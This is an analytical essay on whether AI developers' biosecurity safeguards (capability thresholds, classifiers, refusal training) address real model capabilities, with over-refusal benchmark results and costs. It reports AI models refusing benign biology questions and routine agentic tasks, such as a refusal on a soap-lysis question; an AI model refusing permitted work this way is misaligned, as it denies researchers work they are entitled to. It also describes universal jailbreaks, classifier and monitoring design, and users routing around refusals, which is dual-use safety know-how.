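In the acquisition trial that the Future of Life Institute listed, Opus 4 came close to Anthropic's limit. *Claude 4*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the new models, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio is about 2.5, and Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest acceptable ratio, so by that figure alone Opus 4 passed.

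However, the summary gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). A trial with eight to ten people per group could not distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8. Anthropic sensibly treated the result as too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

Besides the classifiers, Anthropic added slower monitoring that checks conversations afterwards, offered rewards to people who report ways around the safeguards, and watched forums and black markets where such methods circulate. The safeguards mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many questions. Vetted organizations could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

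More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Unlike the biology classifiers, these controls would have some value even if Opus 4 could not help anyone make a weapon, because the weights are worth stealing for other reasons.

Anthropic called the decision provisional. It was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might return to ASL-2 if the model did not. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since then and that the evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous.

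### Claude Sonnet 4, below the threshold

Claude Sonnet 4 came out with Opus 4 and was the smaller improvement. According to Anthropic, its gains on CBRN tests were noteworthy but did not approach the level of concern. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Sonnet 4 had several safeguards against weapons requests, although Anthropic had concluded that it was below the threshold for giving serious help with weapons. The model was under the ASL-2 standard, which required Anthropic to train models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, detect misuse automatically, and enforce a usage policy that restricts catastrophic uses. Anthropic also filtered the data customers used for further training and checked the resulting models, so customers could not easily remove the refusals.

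Those safeguards can still be useful, because a model below the threshold can provide some uplift. In the acquisition trial, the ratio for Sonnet 4 was 1.70. With the same control group, that corresponds to a score of about 43% (0.25 × 1.70), compared with 25% for people using the internet. The groups were too small to establish that the gain was real, but a developer that accepts a ratio of up to 2.8 is allowing some uplift.

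*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes broad agreement on a threshold of "non-expert uplift", which concerns specialized knowledge and troubleshooting help. Industry thresholds like this are not designed to mark the point where a model begins to help. The paper contrasts this threshold with a risk threshold, which would put a number on the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold measures danger directly, but developers find it hard to apply because their estimates of future harm are so uncertain. A report that a model is below a capability threshold therefore doesn't show how much risk remains, or for whom.

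Sonnet 4's refusal training also covers far more than CBRN-3. The standard refers to requests for help in causing harm generally, including harms much smaller than a mass-casualty attack. To show that the training is vacuous for weapons, an auditor would need to show that Sonnet 4 without safeguards gives almost no uplift over the baseline. Anthropic didn't need to show that to justify ASL-2.

### OpenAI's "High" models

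OpenAI announced its change of classification in advance. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company's executives expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level for biological risk. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the model as "High" and activated the corresponding safeguards. It then did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. But it judged gpt-oss, released at about the same time, to be below "High" even after extra training.

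*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of biological refusals, reports that OpenAI kept the classification for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra has it too, again as a precaution, although its scores on the tests of laboratory knowledge make the evidence stronger. OpenAI relies on those tests because it assumes that learning laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice.

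The evidence that Astra is below "Critical" is more consistent, since it fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level. In one, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell will still assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528, above a simple baseline's 0.288 but below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set the threshold on expert advice and calls it preliminary, so missing it by 0.072 is weaker evidence than it appears.

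### Google's precautions on Gemini

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets alert thresholds below them. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates whether the model may also have reached the Critical Capability Level. If it cannot rule this out, it applies safeguards as though the model had.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how this worked for two models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert, and at first the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. This is the only case in the table where a developer resolved its doubt about a model.

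Google DeepMind kept precautionary safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro even though the model reached neither the Critical Capability Level nor the alert. Its lower classification does not show that it was less capable than Deep Think. It did significantly better on some molecular biology questions, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test was not significantly different. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro by a different standard because it had revised its framework in September 2025 to focus on expected real-world harm. Marshall and colleagues record the model as having reached the CBRN alert, but Google DeepMind reported that it had not.

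Testers found that Gemini 3 Pro gave some uplift, so its safeguards are not a clear example of vacuous ones, even though its developer says the model is below even the warning level. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model saved people time by summarizing public information, but its answers lacked the detail needed to act on them. Outside testers of its chemistry and biology thought it might save time for technically trained users, but they found that it gave people with less training little benefit and sometimes made things worse.

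On nuclear weapons, the model's answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what is on the web. Separate outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels, and concluded that its answers were not complete or actionable enough to give significant uplift. Khlaaf's criticism of the nuclear classifier was about Claude, a different model, so these results do not settle that dispute. But they show that a developer can publish a summary comparing a model's nuclear answers with a baseline without releasing the answers.

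On this evidence, safeguards that stopped untrained people from using Gemini 3 Pro for weapons probably prevented very little in late 2025, though those that stopped trained people may have delayed them somewhat. Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind also placed the later Gemini 3.1 Pro below the Critical Capability Level and again deployed precautionary safeguards.

### Anthropic's admission about its thresholds

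By early 2026, Anthropic considered the uncertainty itself a problem. It had hoped that once a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could add safeguards and publish the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to add them too.

In a February 2026 post about the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this had mostly not happened. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models had come close to some of them, and it often could not tell whether they had crossed. It had added safeguards in those cases, but because it was uncertain itself, it had "a weak external case" for joint industry action.

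Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models now passed most tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

The admission matters for precautionary safeguards in general. A developer can reasonably protect its own model because it cannot rule out a danger, but a government or competitor asked to accept the same burdens may want evidence that the danger exists. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting its highest safety levels alone, so better measurements might not have been enough.

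Anthropic thought the policy had worked better inside the company, where staff had developed more accurate classifiers because of it and ASL-3 had proved workable at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version in 2023.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a report on overall risk every three to six months. According to an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 2*, the company now puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This may suit the evidence better, but it will make it harder for outsiders to record whether a capability was shown.

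### The newest Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the difficulty. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organizations can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

The card's summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the main text Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident about the threshold. It treats the model "conservatively" as having crossed it, and concludes from automated tests that it "may" have. OpenAI's card for Astra also states in one passage that the model reaches "High" in biology, but later calls this a precaution. An auditor who read only the summaries would record both capabilities as shown.

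Doubt about one model's capabilities can also affect how the next is treated. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had treated earlier models. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, considers this reasonable, and it is, because a stronger model will usually be at least as dangerous as a weaker one. However, these later decisions are not evidence that the first was right.

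Anthropic says in its card that it may spend less time discussing whether a model crosses a threshold if it has already applied the required protections. This saves effort at each release, but it may also mean that nobody finds out whether the safeguards are necessary.

Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

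Tests of Mythos 5.1 gave similar evidence. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved experts meaningful time. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. In a separate defensive exercise, teams of one biologist and one AI expert had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. But the model reassured users about obstacles that turned out to be real, and it rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2 but restricted access to dual-use biology research anyway.

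The news site gentic.news argues that decisions like this expose a flaw in the thresholds, because incomplete measurement makes a verdict of "not crossed" more likely. It proposes intermediate warning levels. The criticism fits CB-2 better than CB-1, where Anthropic decides doubtful cases the other way. Google DeepMind's alerts are already a warning level of this kind, but they did not end the practice of adding safeguards before a model reaches the alert level.

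### Small open models

Small open models are probably the most likely to have vacuous safeguards, and their developers seldom publish a decision about any threshold. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tested how five such models respond to biology questions. Four gave separate results for harmless and hazardous topics.

| Model | Refused harmless biology | Refused questions close to hazards |
|---|---|---|
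| Phi-3-mini | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 30% | 91% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0% | 0% |

Phi-3-mini and the Qwen model refused nearly everything, so their refusals had little to do with how dangerous a question was. Gemma 2 never refused outright but gave hedged answers to every question close to a hazard. The fifth model, a small version of Gemma 4, refused 65 of 75 questions when they had the formatting that normally marks a user's message, and none without it.

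One independent researcher carried out the audit over a hackathon weekend, using only 75 questions, 23 of them about harmless biology. Phi-3-mini refused 20 of those 23, and the Qwen model refused 19. Even if the 23 were a random sample of harmless biology questions, the 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates would be about 68% to 95% for Phi-3-mini and 63% to 93% for the Qwen model. Automated judges labeled the answers, and a software error at first mislabeled 29 of Gemma 2's answers as refusals. DeLeeuw corrected those labels, but a similar error elsewhere would change the comparison.

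DeLeeuw also asked about psilocybin, an illegal drug that researchers are studying as a treatment for depression. Gemma 2 refused 25% to 50% of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms but none about hazardous biology. This suggests that its refusals depend partly on whether a subject is illegal or taboo. However, the percentages are all multiples of 25, so each may be based on as few as four questions.

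The audit did not test what the models could do. They are small enough that they are unlikely to give substantial help with weapons, and the larger Apertus model gave no useful weapons instructions when its developers tested it with its refusals removed. But the high refusal rates alone show only that the safeguards were poorly targeted. They don't establish that the models lacked the capability the safeguards were meant to block.

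### One usage policy for every model

Usage policies usually don't vary with a model's capabilities. OpenAI says its policies apply to all its services, so the same bans cover its weakest and strongest models. Anthropic's ASL-2 standard required a usage policy that restricted catastrophic uses, whether or not a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

If an auditor counts policy bans, such as a ban on weapons development, as safeguards, almost every weak model has at least one safeguard against a capability it lacks. Any estimate of how often this happens depends on whether the auditor counts policies, individual classifiers or whole models. A ban on weapons development may be useful even when the model cannot help, because it gives the provider grounds to close the account of someone who is trying to build a weapon. The ban alone blocks no answers, but a classifier that enforces it may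 block legitimate requests and so needs its own justification.

### Laws triggered by training compute

Some laws apply to a model based on how much computation was used to train it, which regulators can check before anyone has tested what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶.

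A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. For a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European limit but below the Californian one. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would need about 7 × 10²³, one-fourteenth of the European limit. The small models in DeLeeuw's audit are almost certainly far below both limits, so these rules do not explain their refusals.

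Training compute is a poor measure of any particular danger. Removing every document about pathogens from the training data would hardly change the training compute, but it might greatly reduce what the model knows about biological weapons. A smaller model with specialized training could be more dangerous in one field than a much larger general one.

As Anthropic describes them, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European codes of practice require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. These laws do not require a developer to block a fixed list of questions once a model passes the limit. An assessment that finds no dangerous capability can still be useful, because an auditor needs that finding to identify a vacuous safeguard. The AI Act also lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the limit, so testing can in principle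 remove the extra duties as well as justify them.

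## The cost to legitimate users

A vacuous safeguard prevents no harm, so no benefit offsets the burden it places on users. The main problem is false refusals, which are refusals or blocks of legitimate requests. A student may lose only a few minutes to one, but a researcher who has built a model into a longer project may have to start again with a different model. Safeguards that do prevent harm also cause false refusals, so an auditor has to count false refusals for both kinds of safeguard.

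### Measuring false refusals

The basic method is to send a model requests it should answer and count how many it refuses. According to Weidener and colleagues, the first test devoted to this was XSTest, which has 250 handwritten safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

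In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced part of the problem to the examples developers use for refusal training. The refusals in these examples usually begin with a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim suspected that models learn to link the phrase to words that are common in harmful requests. A model trained this way may refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon because it has learned to refuse questions about blowing up a house.

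To test this, they trained small models on 256 safety examples, with and without the stock phrase. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on the full examples and 71% after training on the reasons alone. On two sets of harmful requests, the model trained on the full examples complied with 2% of each, while the model trained on the reasons alone complied with 2% of one and 6% of the other. Developers can therefore avoid some false refusals with a small loss of safety, though large commercial models may respond differently.

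### Why the refusal rate misleads

A model's overall refusal rate combines correct refusals with false ones. RefusalBench, the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, separates them. Each of its 47 tasks comes in three versions: benign (an ordinary human protein), borderline (a protein from a serious pathogen) and dual-use (a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen). Dual-use work could serve good or harmful ends.

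They summarize each model's results with Youden's J, a statistic that is also common in medical testing:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of benign requests refused

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate, whatever that rate is.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, at 94.6%. It hardly distinguished between dual-use prompts, of which it refused 95.3%, and benign ones, of which it refused 91.5%, so its J is 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038. Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused about half as many prompts overall but had the highest J.

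| Model | All prompts refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% | 32.9% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.004 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than Opus 4.5, but 21 of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 consistently refused were benign. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those, and its higher refusal rate is not evidence that Claude became safer.

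False refusals also depended on the task. Anthropic's four models together refused about 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme. But 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the benign prompts.

J depends on which requests count as dangerous. Many of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts ask for a protein that binds to a toxin, which is also how a scientist might begin developing an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts that ask openly for something harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of these 15. Its J is 0.13 when the dual-use prompts are used as the dangerous requests and 0.92 when the 15 are used instead. An auditor who considers toxin research legitimate should use the 15.

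J does not depend on the model's capability. A model that recognized every dangerous request would have a J of 1 even if it could not have answered any of them correctly, so a vacuous safeguard can get a perfect score.

### BioTIER's three tiers

BioTIER, SecureBio's test of biological refusals, covers a wider range of biology. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers:

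- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around DNA screening. Models should refuse these prompts for all general users.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers subjects such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should refuse these prompts for the public but could answer them for verified researchers.
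- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to each of 52 models ten times. They counted a response as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it or if at least two of three AI judges found that it lacked what the user had asked for. On the first two tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also made the most false refusals, answering only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%.

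Sonnet 4.6's J on this test is 0.964 − 0.237 = 0.727. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a J of roughly 0.7 in July 2026, when it refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The two scores are similar because J treats both kinds of error as equally bad. But Gemini let through more than a quarter of the hazardous prompts, compared with fewer than 4% for Sonnet. Which result is better depends on how much harm the answers could do, which in turn depends on what each model is capable of.

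BioTIER does not measure that, because its judges do not check whether an answer is accurate or usable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows why this matters. Beam refused 64.6% of the hazardous prompts, the second-highest rate among 13 models, and answered slightly fewer harmless ones than the other models. Its developers had judged that Beam gave no material help with biological weapons beyond what open-weight models already offered. If they were right, most of its correct refusals withheld little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, while legitimate users were still wrongly refused.

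### Requests close to dangerous subjects

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that most models answered almost every harmless prompt. The strictest models wrongly refused some, mostly those close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio regards these refusals as errors of judgment rather than blanket refusals of biology, and thinks developers could correct many of them by defining more clearly what models should refuse.

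Ten of the 24 themes in BioTIER's harmless tier, including virology, biosafety and bioweapons, are there to test the boundary. Sonnet 4.6's false-refusal rate of 23.7% therefore probably overstates how often it would refuse an ordinary biology student.

The argument is less convincing for RefusalBench, whose benign prompts concern human proteins and carry no biosecurity warnings. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% of BioTIER's harmless prompts but 76.6% of RefusalBench's. The kind of request probably explains much of the difference, because many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's are requests for protein design methods. Refusals could therefore make the model nearly useless to a protein designer while only slightly inconveniencing a student.

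BioTIER's hazardous prompts also tend to be longer and more practical than its harmless ones. A model could therefore seem to recognize danger just by refusing long, practical requests. RefusalBench largely avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the target.

False refusals may still do substantial harm even if nearly all of them involve questions close to dangerous subjects. Virologists, vaccine developers and biosecurity researchers ask such questions as part of their work, some of which protects against the same threats as the safeguards. Security professionals have a similar problem with questions about hacking.

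### Refusals during longer tasks

A single refusal can ruin a long task if an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps) has to complete every step. For example, if a 20-step task has an independent 5% chance of refusal at each step, the agent will finish only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented ones that conceal a hazard. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One invented task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by examining an attached file.

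The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which would give it a negative J.

Combinations that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the safeguards responded to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had examined the data. For example, the filter for GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused only another 4%.

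A negative J is less damning here than on BioTIER. Wintermute and colleagues kept alarming words out of the tasks with hidden hazards, and an agent that misses a concealed toxin may lack the skill to find it. They also say the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so a cautious developer might reasonably want its agent to refuse some of them. For security reasons, they have published only two of the 107 tasks, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many routine tasks an agent could reasonably refuse.

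LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of the researchers, Patrick Boyle, who described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". LatchBio, which helped create the test, makes software for biologists, so it has an interest in fewer refusals. These benchmarks count refusals but do not measure the time or research that scientists lose to them.

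### Changes after release

Providers can adjust their filters, so a false-refusal rate can quickly go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% on November 5. It refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts on both dates, so its J rose from about 0.36 to 0.56.

The change amounted to about 28 more answers on the 144 harmless prompts. In October, Opus 5.5's refusals of those prompts had brought no measurable benefit on the hazardous ones. However, BioTIER uses direct questions, so it cannot show whether the new filter is easier to trick. Even after the change, Opus 5.5 refused 43% of the harmless prompts, more than any of the 52 models in the original study.

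SecureBio attributes the change to the filters around the model. It notes that Anthropic had reported that it was still reducing false alarms from its classifiers. Filters can also become stricter or looser on dangerous requests. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15.

Developers sometimes accept many false refusals at first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When the classifier detected a biology query, the system sent it to the less capable Opus 5, so users could still get an answer. An update in August reduced these transfers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly helping people with questions about health or education.

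Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the original classifier addressed a real capability but was poorly targeted. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In effect, people with biology questions got worse service so that everyone else could have the model sooner. After the update, Fable 5 still transferred professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic planned to reopen these areas through verified access.

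### A question about soap

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), scientists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a small comparison of six models that shows what a false refusal looks like. Laboratories use saponin, a soap-like substance, to break open human cells in a patient's sample and remove their DNA, which makes the DNA of any microbes easier to study. The two scientists asked the models why this method works best in very salty conditions.

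Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five models wrote reports, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded them. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got the highest marks, 85%, when set to maximum effort. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 5, got 75%. The refusal cost two cents, and DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents and took less than four minutes.

This test used a single question and a single grader, so it can't be used to rank the models. But it shows that this refusal provided no protection, since anyone could get a good answer from several open-weight models or from an older Claude model. Constantinides also describes erratic refusals by earlier versions of Opus. In the same week, Opus refused to explain the term *k*-mer (a short stretch of genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

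Attackers can switch models too. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts, and that adding other models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if equally capable open models answer freely. The safeguards might still delay an attacker who needs a newer model's abilities, but they add little protection for questions that older models can answer well.

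### Rare attacks among millions of conversations

When dangerous requests are rare, as with the nuclear classifier, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks. To see by how much, consider a hypothetical service with 10 million biology conversations, of which 100 are dangerous attempts. Its classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

correct blocks = 100 × 0.95 = 95

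wrong blocks = (10,000,000 − 100) × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one in 1,050 of the classifier's blocks is correct, even though its J is 0.94, well above the highest in the RefusalBench table (0.787). J is calculated from two rates, so it doesn't reflect how many people are in each group. For wrong blocks not to outnumber correct ones, the classifier could block only about one harmless conversation in 105,000.

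If the model could not have helped with any of the dangerous attempts, the 95 correct blocks prevent no harm, and the only effect on users is about 100,000 wrong blocks. With a more accurate classifier, the correct blocks would still prevent no harm.

If the model could have helped, the same numbers may be acceptable. Suppose each wrong block costs the user $10 in lost time, or about $1 million in total. The classifier is worth that cost if each correct block prevents more than about $10,500 of expected harm ($1 million ÷ 95). For an attack that does $1 trillion in damage, a block would prevent that much expected harm if it lowered the chance of the attack by just over one in 100 million. False alarms alone therefore do not show that a safeguard is unjustified, because the case for it depends on whether the model makes an attack more likely, which uplift trials try to measure.

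### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

No one has published a figure for how many dangerous biology requests a real service receives. The closest is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential.

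The 35 efforts are not directly comparable to the 100 dangerous attempts in the hypothetical example, because they come from one group of users rather than the whole service, most were apparently harmless, and a single effort can include thousands of messages. But if all 35 had been single dangerous conversations, the hypothetical classifier would have blocked about 33 of them and still blocked about 100,000 harmless ones.

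Anthropic also describes five cases that it considered worrying, and its safeguards had mixed effects on them:

- The classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer later sent requests that Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models.
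- A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave mainly clerical help.
- Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus.
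- Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects concerned new compounds.

The bird flu case is some evidence that a safeguard can reduce the help a determined person gets, provided Anthropic is right about what the weaker models could do. The chikungunya case shows that the benefit can disappear if another company's model is as good and refuses less. Anthropic does not say which models received the diverted requests or how well they answered.

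It is also uncertain whether any of the five cases involved a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes the biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz, who points out that all the pathogens occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health, and says that studying them "is not suspicious on its own". The scientists had hidden their locations to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. This could be a sign of secret weapons work, but Koblentz says they may have just wanted the best tools.

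This uncertainty affects every estimate of false refusals in real use. Benchmark writers decide in advance which prompts are dangerous, but a company reviewing real conversations often cannot tell, even after an investigation. Blocking the chikungunya researchers was a false refusal if they were developing a vaccine, but a correct one if they were working on a weapon.

### The running cost of classifiers

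Classifiers also use computing power to check conversations, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version increased computing costs by 23.7%. In separate research, Anthropic reported that screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku increased them by about 25%.

The newer system uses much less computing because it works in two stages. First, a simple program called a probe checks the signals the main model produces internally as it processes a conversation, looking for signs of danger. This takes almost no extra computing. Only conversations that the probe flags go to a larger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the system, reports that this takes one-fortieth as much computing as running the larger classifier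 on everything. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% extra computing.

For a company that spends $100 million a year running a model, the first version of the safeguard would have cost $23.7 million a year and the newer one about $1 million. If the model lacks the capability the safeguard is meant to block, all of that money is wasted, but at 1% the computing cost is probably minor compared with the false refusals.

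The newer system also blocks fewer legitimate requests. The first version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, while the newer one refused 0.05% during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the 0.05% rate, wrong blocks in the hypothetical example would fall from about 100,000 to about 5,000.

But biologists may see a higher rate, because the 0.05% covers conversations on every subject. If 1% of conversations were about biology and all the false refusals fell on them, the hypothetical service would wrongly block 5% of biology conversations, or about 500,000.

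## The cost to credibility and to work on other risks

Critics also blame early safeguards for two losses that are much harder to measure than false refusals, which an auditor can count. If a developer warns about a capability that its model turns out to lack, people may not believe its next warning. Guarding against absent capabilities may also take effort away from reducing harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud.

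### The staged release of GPT-2

People often cite OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a premature warning. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code.

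The full model was unreliable. OpenAI wrote that a good passage usually took a few tries, that about half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. The company called its decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could build a similar model and hoped to give people time to discuss the implications first.

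Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8% of the full size and the next one about a quarter. A version half the full size followed in August. OpenAI planned to publish the full model a few months later unless its research partners' findings or misuse of the August version gave it reason not to.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, after other developers had released larger models. It reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Cornell University researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce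 propaganda for four ideologies.

These findings suggest that the last stage of withholding prevented little, since the half-size model was already public and almost as convincing. They do not show that the original fear was groundless. The full model was not public during those nine months, so we would expect a lack of misuse whether or not it was dangerous. The propaganda experiment showed what the model could write, but not whether it would help a propagandist achieve more. OpenAI never published a measurement of uplift, so nobody could say how large a capability it was guarding against.

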